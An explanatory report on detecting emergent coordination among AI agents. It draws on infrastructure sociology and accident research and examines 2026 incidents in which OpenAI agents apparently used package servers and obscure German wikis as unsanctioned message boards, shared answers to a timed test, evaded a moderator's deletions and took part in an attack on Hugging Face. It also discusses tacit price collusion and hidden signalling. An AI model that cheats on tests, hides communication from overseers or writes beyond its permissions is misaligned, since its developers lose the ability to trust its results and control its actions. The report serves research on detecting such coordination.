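# Detecting emergent coordination among AI agents before it causes a failure

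## What is emergent coordination among AI agents, and what would count as detecting it early?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. Software runs the model in a loop, carrying out each step the model plans and returning the result as input for the next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent because it lets the system try one approach, see how it went and try another. Emergent coordination occurs when several such agents behave jointly in a way that no person designed or instructed, whether or not they exchange messages.

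Coordination can involve many agents. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its hardware allows. Each copy has its own task and working memory, so it behaves as a separate agent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of cybersecurity tests in July 2026. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models, or billions running cheaper ones. A large population of agents may have relatively few people behind it. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

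These copies may share a model, with its tendencies and blind spots, and the wording of their instructions. They may also use the same tools, websites, markets or package server, from which programs download software components. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected their agents on purpose. Agents working for different employees could still interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase, and system diagrams don't show these connections.

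### Four routes to joint behaviour

The most obvious route is an unsanctioned communication channel, one that the developer did not provide or intend. OpenAI reported that its agents made one in 2026 by writing files into a package server. Such channels leave a lot of evidence. The messages are stored as text, usually with a time and often with a sender, and the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, sometimes contains a matching passage. But someone has to think to look for messages in a package server. Agents could also hide signals in their choice of words, the size of a bid or the timing of an action, and Reid and colleagues warn that training agents not to discuss collusion openly would encourage hidden signaling.

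Agents can also influence one another without sending messages. For example, one agent might edit a file, and another might read it and change its plan. Biologists call this kind of coordination through traces stigmergy, as when an ant follows a scent trail that earlier ants laid. It can begin before agents communicate directly. Wijk and colleagues found that agents on OpenAI's package server could see which packages others were fetching before any of them sent a message. The evidence for this kind of influence is the history of the shared object, which shows its versions, when each was written, and which account wrote it. Each entry looks like ordinary work, and a log of writes alone cannot establish influence, because an investigator also needs to know who read the file before acting.

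Tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another without an agreement, leaves less evidence. Suppose several sellers each give an agent the task of maximising profit. Rivals match an agent's price cuts, so everyone earns less, but they also follow its price increases, so everyone earns more. After enough rounds, prices settle at a high level without the agents exchanging any messages that could be intercepted. The record of prices and the order in which they changed is ambiguous evidence, since a rise in everyone's costs would also push prices up together. An agent's chain of thought might state the reasoning explicitly, but it would be in the private records of each seller or its supplier.

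Agents can also show correlated behaviour, where they act alike because they share a model, data or instructions, without influencing one another. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of a single model, given the same instructions, would probably agree at least as often as these different models did. For example, thousands of shopping agents might all switch to the same energy supplier within a minute of a small price cut. This could look like an organised campaign from outside, but if half of the agents were removed, the rest would still switch.

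That thought experiment shows why coordination in the strict sense excludes correlated behaviour. Agents coordinate only if what one does affects what another does, whereas correlated agents act alike because of a common cause. Evidence of a common cause can come from deployment records (which model version, which prompt, which data feed) and from reruns in which an agent working entirely alone makes the same choice. To address a blind spot that the agents share, an operator would have to vary the models or the prompts, because closing a channel only stops messages.

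Correlated behaviour can also become coordination through traces during a single episode. Suppose the energy supplier responds to the rush of customers by raising its price, and all the agents then switch to the next supplier. Each agent's move now affects the others through the price.

### Two booksellers and a book about flies

An episode from 2011 shows the mechanism in its simplest form. The programs involved followed fixed rules and were not AI agents, so one line of arithmetic can describe the whole system. That spring, a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print standard work. Used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

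Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the cause by reloading the page. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

or growth of almost 27% a day. AskWoody's *The Making of a Fly*, a newsletter item from the same month, gives the book's original price as $32.95. From there, the number of rounds *n* needed to reach a million dollars is

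*n* = ln(1,000,000 / 32.95) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 10.32 / 0.2378 ≈ 43.4

so the price passes a million in the 44th round, after a little more than six weeks. The real starting price is unknown, but it hardly matters: a start at $100 would save only five rounds.

Each rule made sense by itself. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Such rules were ordinary. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes the *Financial Times* on software that could hold a seller's price $1 below a rival's. Bordeebook's rule looks odder, since it guaranteed the higher price. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not own a copy. It had excellent ratings and hoped that some buyers would pay extra for them, but it would have had to buy the other copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin over the other seller's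 price. Against a rival with a fixed price, either rule settles after one step. When the two rules respond to each other, prices climb without limit if the product of their multipliers exceeds 1 and sink towards zero if it is below 1. Neither seller could calculate that product from its own rule alone. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) makes the general point about AI agents that a system can go wrong while every agent in it behaves as intended, and that no single agent has a view of the whole.

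Someone with two days of price history could have predicted bordeebook's peak price to within $50. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price on the first day as $2,198,177.95, which is 1.270589 times profnath's. By the end of the next day, bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57, again 1.270589 times profnath's. Eight more rounds of increases at the same rate would bring it to about $23,698,700. The actual peak, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93.

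If the loop did start at $32.95, the price after three rounds was about $67, which nobody would find remarkable for an out-of-print textbook. People looked when the price became absurd, but the usable sign was the repeating ratio, which was already in the data more than seven weeks before the peak.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the book was listed at $237.19 four days later. Someone had apparently corrected the price but left at least one of the rules running. This is hard to call tacit collusion, since neither seller stood to gain from a price that no one would pay. Each program reacted to the other's posted price, which served as a trace.

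### What "early" means, and for whom

A breakdown is a visible interruption of service or visible harm that makes people look at the system behind it. A precursor is an observable event before a failure that could have led someone to act. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Eisen mentions no sale at the inflated prices, so the fly book is at worst a near miss. Detection lead time is the time between the first usable sign of coordination and the harm that followed.

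A sign is usable only if someone has access to it, can tell it from routine activity, and still has time to act. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. Lead time can also vary greatly depending on which sign it is counted from, so a stated lead time means little unless that sign is named. OpenAI's technical report on the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face places its agents' first unexpected communication in May, an outage in early July, and the intrusion after that. The lead time is around two months if counted from the May communication, but only days if counted from the outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company conceded some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

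It also depends on who is looking. Five kinds of observer matter, and the bookselling case has a counterpart for most of them.

| Observer | Counterpart in the book case | View of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trains the model | Makers of pricing software | Model behaviour in training and tests; reasoning text and activity across many customers, if it hosts the model |
| Deployer, which puts agents to work | The two sellers | Its own agents' instructions and actions, but seldom those of the agents they meet |
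| Operator of a shared service | Amazon | Traffic from every agent that uses the service, usually without the reasons behind it |
| Affected outsider | Eisen's laboratory | Effects only |
| Regulator | None appears | Little at first, but it may have the power to demand records from several parties |

Amazon was in the best position to see both price series from the beginning, but an outsider with a web browser worked out the loop, because he wanted the book and was curious about the price. Reid and colleagues describe the same difficulty when agents belong to many organisations, because no single participant can see patterns across the population. This is the reason for population-level monitoring, which measures many agents together to find patterns that no single agent's record shows.

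Such monitoring will turn up plenty of harmless coordination. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which a thousand agents chose between two meaningless options and came to agree, though nobody had told them to or rewarded them for it. Engineers also deliberately encourage coordination. Clement Pang builds software for running many agents at once. In his experience, reported in *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), agents given a shared specification that they can read and edit organise themselves around it, adding logs, research and design sketches. An alarm that responded to every sign of influence between agents would go off constantly in Pang's system, and its users would soon switch it off.

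Deciding that something is wrong takes a further standard, such as a rule the agents broke or a person who is worse off. Eisen could tell from the ratios that the two prices moved together, but he needed the price of a used copy to know that they were absurd.

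## Why do sociologists say that infrastructure is noticed only when it breaks, and are they right?

Eisen's laboratory looked into two sellers' pricing rules only because they had produced an absurd price. Sociologists of technology make a similar but more general claim, that people use pipes, cables, standards and software without thinking about them until the water stops or the server goes down. The usual source for this claim, *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996), lists "becomes visible upon breakdown" among the properties of infrastructure.

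The claim rests on an older idea about attention, which Jackson's *Rethinking Repair* traces to the philosopher Martin Heidegger. He argued that while a tool works as expected, its user attends to the task and barely notices the tool. When it jams, the user has to inspect it and work out what is wrong. The American pragmatists William James and John Dewey likewise held that deliberate thought begins where habit fails. If these philosophers are right, users overlook a system because it works well, and they need some other reason to examine it.

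### Software for worm biologists

Star and Ruhleder were studying the Worm Community System, software that computer scientists built in the early 1990s for biologists who worked on the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. About 1,400 biologists in some 120 laboratories around the world worked on the worm. The software combined genetic maps, research notes, a directory of scientists and the field's newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. Star and Ruhleder worked on the project as ethnographers, researchers who learn about a group by spending time in it. Over three years they interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists in 25 laboratories and reported their findings to the designers.

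Most of the biologists liked the system, but most never signed on, largely because of problems with the computing setup around it. The software ran under Unix, an operating system few of them knew, and a student said one colleague took three months to get something to print. In one laboratory, the worm group depended on a machine that belonged to plant researchers upstairs and could use it only on evenings and weekends. The richest laboratory had a large grant to connect the biology buildings on its campus but was still waiting for its network and workstations. One of the poorest used the system actively on outdated PCs because its head enjoyed tinkering. Meanwhile, the web arrived, and many biologists settled for simpler tools they could access.

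Star and Ruhleder also met people who said they were using the system when they were not, so a survey would have recorded many users. One of them spent almost a week in a large city looking for a user. Everyone she asked knew of somebody in another laboratory who supposedly used it. They thought the steps left before they could use it themselves were trivial and expected to finish them any day. Star (2002), in *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, adds that some biologists used the system in front of the evaluators and then went back to familiar software.

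The 1996 paper lists eight properties of infrastructure. Star's 1999 article *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* adds a ninth, as Martin Eve records in *Notes on Susan Leigh Star's The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (2020).

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other structures, technologies and social arrangements |
| Transparency | It supports a task without anyone having to assemble it afresh each time |
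| Reach or scope | It extends beyond one event or one site |
| Learned as part of membership | Members of a group take it for granted, while newcomers have to learn it |
| Links with conventions of practice | It shapes habits and habits shape it, as with the QWERTY keyboard |
| Embodiment of standards | It plugs into other tools in a standard way |
| Built on an installed base | It inherits the strengths and limits of what was there before, as when optical fibre follows old railway lines |
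| Becomes visible upon breakdown | People notice it when the server is down, the bridge washes out or the power fails |
| Fixed in modular increments | People change it piece by piece, never all at once |

The worm study supports some of these properties much better than others. It documents in detail how habits, standards and old equipment got in the way of a new system. It offers little evidence about breakdown, because for most of the biologists the software never worked well enough to fade into the background. They noticed it because it was hard to start using. Star and Ruhleder illustrate the breakdown property with a server, a bridge and a blackout, but they did not count how often people notice a system before it fails, so the property is a plausible observation about attention rather than a measured result.

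They described infrastructure as a relation between a system and the people who use it for something, so they asked *when* something is an infrastructure rather than *what* one is. Later writers often credit them with the image of infrastructure as a layer that sinks out of sight, but they called that image "neither useful nor accurate". A cook treats the water supply as a settled part of making dinner, while a plumber treats it as the job and a city planner as a variable in a complicated equation. When the water stops, the cook notices the pipes, but the plumber was already aware of them. Star's later examples include a blackboard, which a teacher relies on and a janitor has to clean, and the graphics on a web page, which are a barrier to a blind reader.

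A package server is background for the engineers whose programs download from it but daily work for the people who run it, so those people might notice odd files long before anything fails. Unlike plumbing, emergent coordination among AI agents has no designer, so nobody has a plan of it or the job of maintaining it. The people best placed to see it are those whose work touches it, such as server administrators, security staff or whoever pays the computing bill, and each of them may see only a part.

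### Infrastructure that people do see

The popular version of the claim is that people overlook a system while it works and notice it when it stops working. Critics have found exceptions to both parts.

In *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure*, the anthropologist Larkin (2013) disputes the claim that working infrastructure goes unnoticed. He calls it "a partial truth" and, as a general description of infrastructure, "flatly untenable", and he includes one of his own books among the works that had repeated it. Governments often build infrastructure so that people will look at it. When Indonesia launched its Palapa satellite, President Suharto held a ceremonial dagger like those Javanese monarchs had carried. It had 17 jewels, for the date of the country's independence, and one of them was the launch button. In Mongolia, people called electricity "Lenin's light". Residents of one Mumbai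 slum named their two water pipes after the political parties that had supplied them, and a party that wants votes in return for a pipe needs voters to notice it.

Few of these displays have a counterpart in emergent coordination, which nobody builds for an audience. Larkin's more useful advice is to ask how and why people make infrastructure visible or invisible. Star's 1999 article gives the example of nurses, whose work is overlooked if they don't document it, but hospital accountants can start cutting it if they do. People who know how a system really works may therefore have reasons to keep quiet. A company whose pricing agents are earning unusually high margins may not be eager to find out how.

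Other cases in Larkin's review involve people who know a system well because they can't rely on it or have to watch what they spend on it. Rural Zanzibaris knew how much electricity each of their appliances used, and residents of Soweto could take apart, reassemble and hack their water meters. In the Nigerian city of Jos, where supplies of petrol, electricity and water are intermittent, Trovalla and Trovalla (2015), in *Infrastructure as a divination tool*, found residents constantly trying to work out the logic behind the interruptions, and even reading them as signs about matters well beyond the supply. People learn to watch a service they can't rely on, so infrastructure goes unnoticed mainly in places where it nearly always works.

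Research on maintenance raises a different difficulty. Graham and Thrift (2007), in *Out of Order*, describe repair as a "missing link" in social theory and argue that the usual picture of infrastructure hides this work from researchers. Jackson goes further by assuming that things are always breaking and that order lasts only because people keep restoring it. On his account, most breakdown never reaches the user. He asks whether fixers therefore know things that designers and users don't. One of his examples is shipbreaking. By some estimates, 80% of the world's commercial ships end up on beaches in Bangladesh or neighbouring India, where workers cut them apart with blowtorches. The ships are plainly visible to these workers, whom histories of shipping seldom mention.

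If Jackson is right, the first traces of a problem will often be in repair records, such as a support ticket or a note that someone restarted a process or cleared a disk that kept filling up. But each repair also removes a reason to look further. If an administrator deletes strange files and restores the service, the coordination that caused the breakdown may go unnoticed for a few more weeks.

The second half of the claim, that breakdown makes people look, has exceptions too. *Marx from the Margins* (2018), in the philosophy journal *Krisis*, notes that infrastructure recedes into routine even where people have come to expect its absence. If a service fails every Tuesday, users plan around Tuesdays and stop asking why. Knox and Gambino (2023), in *Infrastructure*, quote the anthropologist Hannah Appel on how people can fail to notice something either because they meet it very rarely or because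 they meet it all the time. Both could apply to agents. Few people would open an obscure folder where agents had left messages, and the agents' ordinary edits to shared files are so common that nobody would read them.

So people can notice a system that hasn't broken down and overlook one that has. The sociologists' claim is most accurate for the users of a reliable service, who don't have to maintain it and don't object to how it works. That describes most people who rely on AI agents fairly well, but several other groups might notice more.

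### Studying the background on purpose

Star and Ruhleder studied the worm biologists' computers while they were still working, using a method that Geoffrey Bowker, a historian of technology, named infrastructural inversion in 1994. The researcher takes what everyone else treats as background and makes it the subject. Star compares the effect to a Gestalt switch, in which a viewer of an ambiguous drawing suddenly sees the other figure. Histories written this way can show that something as ordinary as the file folder changed how American companies managed their staff.

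Bowker and Star applied the method to the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes that doctors and officials around the world use to record illnesses and causes of death. Reading its more than 2,000 pages closely, they found codes for falling from a car or a commode but none for falling from an elephant. There were codes for addiction to heroin and absinthe but none for addiction to sniffing petrol, a serious problem among urban Aboriginal youth in Australia. Health agencies use these codes to allocate aid and track diseases. The classification had not broken down, and officials went on filling in death certificates, but problems without a code were harder to count.

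Star's 1999 article suggests carrying out the inversion by reading a system in three ways: as a built object, as a record of activity and as a representation of the world. A researcher could read a shared server for agents the same way. As an object, the server has rules about who can write what and how much. As a record, it has logs of which accounts fetched which files. As a representation, those logs give an incomplete picture of the agents' work, since they omit things such as why an agent wanted a file. An investigator who forgets this will mistake the log for the work itself, much as a survey would have mistaken the biologists' good intentions for actual use of the software.

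Inversion is slow, and someone has to choose which background to study. Larkin uses his own computer to show how open that choice is. The computer depends on electricity, but the electricity industry depends on computers, and both depend on oil, finance and trained staff. Calling one of these the infrastructure means choosing to follow some connections and ignore others. An investigator who studies file storage may find messages between agents but miss coordination through prices.

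Star also took boredom seriously as an obstacle to studying infrastructure. She helped found a Society of People Interested in Boring Things, whose members presented work on subjects such as unemployment forms and the measurement of urine on a surgical ward. Infrastructure often appears as lists of numbers and technical specifications, while researchers prefer to study conversations and rituals. Software can do the tedious reading of logs, but a person still has to decide that the logs are worth reading and what would count as strange in them.

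### What happens before an accident

Accident researchers start from a failure and work backwards. They have found that the period before it is seldom silent.

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, read 84 official accident reports for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He concluded that a disaster usually follows an incubation period, in which events accumulate that contradict people's beliefs about the dangers they face. People overlook or misread these events. Some are wrong about where danger comes from, some have only a fragment of the information, and some play down a threat that has begun to show. The period ends with an incident dramatic enough to change those beliefs. This incident resembles the breakdown in Star's account, but Turner describes a long series of visible events before it.

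One of his cases was a collision at Hixon in Staffordshire in January 1968. An express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic level crossing, and eleven people died. The crossing gave 24 seconds' warning of a train, but the transporter was 148 feet long and moved at about 2 miles an hour, so it needed about a minute to clear the line. Anyone who compared these figures could have seen the danger, but the railway knew the timing of the crossing and the haulage firm knew its vehicle. The firm had written to British Railways after another of its vehicles had a near miss at a different automatic crossing in 1966, and British Railways sent a dismissive reply.

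Turner also described how one problem can act as a decoy for another. In 1966 a heap of coal-mine waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Before the disaster, local complaints had focused on the wet slurry that the National Coal Board was tipping there. Dealing with the slurry seemed to remove the danger, and people paid far less attention to the heap's stability. A company whose agents overload a server could make the same mistake if it adds capacity and doesn't investigate further.

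Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about people who did see the warning signs. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found heat damage to an O-ring as early as the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981. They investigated, found reasons to think that the margin of safety was large enough, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. They came to expect such damage even though it departed from the design, and somewhat worse damage then looked like a small step. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

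She argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and rejected the common story that they had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule. The signs of danger, she argued, were mixed, weak or routine when they arrived. For example, a flight with damage would be followed by several without any. She also stressed what she called structural secrecy, which is how specialisation and reporting lines keep people in one part of an organisation from knowing what another part knows.

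On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. Their charts did not make the case well, partly because the discussion of temperature centred on flights with damage, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The presidential commission on the accident later added the flights without damage, using data that had been available before the launch, and a pattern appeared. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or lower had heat damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. *Challenger*'s joints were far colder than those on any of these flights.

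Charles Perrow was less hopeful that anyone could have put the pieces together. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two design features make serious accidents inevitable in some systems, however careful their operators are. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack to stop or improvise. When a system has both, small faults combine in unforeseen ways and the effects spread before anyone can work out what is happening.

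Perrow's leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Other readings suggested that there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. They took more than two hours to discover the open valve.

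Perrow treated complexity and tight coupling separately because a system can have either without the other. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait a few days. The two booksellers' rules also interacted in a way that neither seller foresaw, but slowly enough that anyone had weeks to step in. Agents that edit a shared document over a month leave similar time to intervene, but agents that react to one another within seconds leave almost none, which is why researchers have applied Perrow's theory to trading firms. The theory therefore predicts that the faster agents react to one another, the less time there will be to notice a problem.

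Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied by studying organisations that should have had many accidents by Perrow's reasoning but had very few. They spent time with air traffic controllers, electricity grid operators and the crews of US Navy aircraft carriers. What they called high-reliability organisations trained constantly, kept several people watching the same operation and let decisions pass to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who developed this work in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), list preoccupation with failure as the first habit of such organisations. Their members treat a near miss as evidence of danger, where others would take it as proof that the safeguards work.

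Researchers in this field like to tell the story of a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. His officers sent the airborne aircraft to bases on land and searched the deck. The next day they commended him in front of the crew because they wanted others to report their mistakes too, even when it disrupted everyone's work.

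In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the US military's handling of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The military had discipline, money and strong reasons to avoid an accident, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. Some began with safety measures that interacted in unexpected ways, and the people responsible had often played down what happened instead of learning from it. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. Still, the Berkeley studies establish that some organisations do catch trouble early, at least when they have a shared command, a well-understood task and years of practice. Agents from different companies that meet on a public website have none of these.

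### Why warnings look obvious afterwards

One objection applies to nearly all of this research: an investigator who knows how the story ended can always find warnings in the record. Baruch Fischhoff provided experimental evidence of the problem in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He had people read about an obscure historical event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were first told which outcome had supposedly occurred rated it as more likely than people who were told nothing, and they judged the facts that pointed towards it to be more relevant. People who knew the outcome could not answer as if they didn't, even when Fischhoff asked them to.

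In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of blame. They gave two groups the same evidence about a river's flood risk. One group had to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. The other group was told that a flood had happened, and most of them judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

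The statistical side of the problem is how often the same sign appears when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that strange traffic on a server precedes nine out of ten serious failures, but also turns up in one ordinary week out of twenty, and that a serious failure follows one week in a thousand. The chance that a week with strange traffic leads to a failure is

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

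or less than 2%. An investigator who begins with the failures will find the sign in nine cases out of ten and may think that the staff were asleep. The staff had seen it dozens of times without consequences. Turner's method is open to this criticism, because he read reports on disasters and had no matching set of reports on organisations that received similar warnings and came to no harm.

Some missed warnings are still real. Vaughan guarded against hindsight by reconstructing the shuttle decisions in order, from documents the engineers wrote at the time. A researcher can also define a sign in advance and count how often it appears in quiet periods, or show the records to reviewers who don't know the outcome. Some signs need less protection against hindsight because they follow from a known mechanism. In the fly book case, a constant ratio between two prices would have been a poor alarm by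 itself, since any seller with simple repricing software could produce one. The loop formed by the two rules would have been a far better alarm, because it was bound to continue until somebody intervened.

### Four possible answers

Together, these studies suggest four answers to whether coordination among AI agents will stay hidden until something fails. More than one answer may apply to a single episode, because a developer, a server administrator and an outsider can each be in a different position.

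Perhaps nobody could have seen the coordination before it caused the failure. Perrow's theory predicts this where agents interact quickly and in combinations that no one has tried. The best evidence for this explanation would be a thorough search that found nothing. Investigators would give the pooled records of every party to reviewers who did not know what had happened, and the reviewers would be unable to tell the run-up to the failure from an ordinary week. A lead time too short for any person or program to use would also support the explanation. A message from before the harm in which someone described the pattern would be strong evidence against it.

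Alternatively, some people may have seen the problem while others did not, as one would expect from Star and Ruhleder's relational account. The evidence would be support tickets, complaints or chat messages that predate the harm, with nothing similar in the records of those who could have stopped the agents. It would also help to know what kept the information from reaching them, such as a contract, a reporting line or people not knowing whom to tell. At Hixon, two organisations each had half of the information needed for the calculation.

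The people in charge may also have seen the coordination and misread it, or understood it and carried on. Turner and Vaughan describe several ways this happens. The evidence would be in the decision-makers' own files, in notes that record the sign but explain it as harmless or treat it as a different problem. A series of such notes, each accepting slightly more than the one before, would point to the normalisation of deviance. Hindsight is the greatest danger in reaching this conclusion, so the test has to be whether the explanation was reasonable given what the people who wrote it knew at the time.

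Finally, the coordination may do harm without ever causing a breakdown, as the disease codes that left out petrol sniffing did. The service would run normally and draw few complaints, but the same would be true if the agents were not coordinating, so the lack of a breakdown is no evidence either way. Evidence has to come from a comparison, for example between prices in two similar markets, only one of which has pricing agents, with differences in cost ruled out.

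## How does coordination start among agents that nobody asked to cooperate?

The best-documented case of emergent coordination was discovered without a failure. Between May and July 2026, thousands of AI agents run by OpenAI edited a few small German wikis to share answers to a timed test. Most of the activity was on DseWiki, a 25-year-old site for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The main account is collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx and three other outside researchers published on 4 September.

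### A timed test and an old wiki

In each run of the test, one agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, had to find a figure on a public statistics website. It then received variations of the question, usually for a total of five questions, with long waits between them. In one task that collusion.wiki describes, the agent had almost 16 minutes to answer the first question, waited about 43 minutes, and later had as little as 65 seconds to answer another. OpenAI intended the agents to read the web without writing to it, but these wikis accepted their edits.

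Many runs of the same task were going at once, some further along than others. An agent on the fourth question could post its questions and answers so far, and an agent still on the second could look them up. TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026) explains that slower agents could then answer almost instantly instead of doing the research.

The agents' first successful edits to DseWiki, on 24 May, were lists of links useful for their tasks. At this stage they could coordinate only through the traces they left on the wiki. They started to address one another directly on 16 June, and about 13,000 edits followed within a week.

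Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the first agent posted anything. An agent that has answered a question gains nothing obvious by publishing the answer. It is also unclear how so many agents found the same obscure site. Willison (2026) suggests in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that if the agents were in training, reinforcement learning could have taught the model to go there. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a good score, so later copies might have started with a habit that earlier ones stumbled on. Von Arx's group could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing. The agents' chain of thought might show the answer, but only OpenAI has it.

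The group put the total at about 18,000 posts. TechSpot counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages under 3,103 usernames in the dataset the group released.

### Who noticed

DseWiki kept working throughout. A human moderator noticed the edits on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam, according to Willison's timeline. That was nine days after the first successful edit and two weeks before activity rose sharply. The moderator later deleted pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June, an agent warned the others about the deletions and made a backup page whose name put it at the end of the alphabet.

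Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and 33 OpenAI-linked addresses visited on 26 June. The agents' edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx's group concluded that OpenAI had found the message board and had probably intervened, although the timing alone can't rule out that the tests simply ended. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite two people familiar with the matter who said that company officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while dealing with the July attack on Hugging Face. A different group of OpenAI's agents had carried out that attack after using a package server as their message board.

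That attack also prompted Von Arx's group to look for agents on the open internet. According to their description, which Willison quotes, they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which kinds of website might accept text from agents with restricted access, then used a script to explore each category it listed. One category was old wikis. When the group reached DseWiki in late August, they saw edits arriving faster than people could write them. The edits were about the sort of narrow technical questions that AI companies put in tests. About half of the usernames hinted at OpenAI, and server logs pointed to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.

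A breakdown elsewhere gave people a reason to search for the agents, which no outage on the wiki had exposed. The moderator had seen the pages three months before the public did, but had no reason to think the spam was a sign of something larger.

OpenAI first said it could not comment on a report it had not seen. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the company's fuller statement from the next day, which classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode separately because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". It added that the field had no clear standard for reporting such events, and on 16 September it published its own, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI's explanation for not disclosing the episode resembles the normalisation of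 deviance that Vaughan described, though only the company's internal notes could show whether its judgement was reasonable at the time.

Once the usernames and phrases were public, other people could search for them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the data to his own agent and was sharing new sites within hours. His group of volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, though most finds were a handful of posts and many were not independently confirmed. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, compared six investigations. All the investigators they spoke to agreed on more than ten sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. They had matched strings of text, usernames and obscure questions, including some about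 cancer in Iowa. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports close to 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages about the Iowa task on text-sharing sites.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, began investigating its own services only after the reports about other websites. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that agents probably operated by OpenAI had taken notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, but that this "did not appear to turn into coordination". The foundation also found that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. If they did, the outage did not lead the foundation to discover the agents.

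### Three choices and one rule

The wiki's edit history shows both what each agent wrote and what it could see. An arriving agent could look only at the page it was about to edit and a feed of the latest edits across the site. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used this history to study where each agent chose to write, what it called itself and how it worded its message. They limited the main analysis to the 1,201 usernames that had written on at least one page devoted to the test.

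About a third of these usernames began by creating a page, and the rest added to an existing one. The wiki had no index, so agents found pages through the feed or by guessing a name. When they added to a page that was new to them, it appeared in the last 100 edits 89% of the time. A page that filled a fifth of those 100 lines was chosen about a fifth of the time. A page's visibility in the feed mattered more than how many authors it already had. Among pages with similar numbers of previous authors, a page with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as a page with one. Once a page had a few authors, having more made no further difference.

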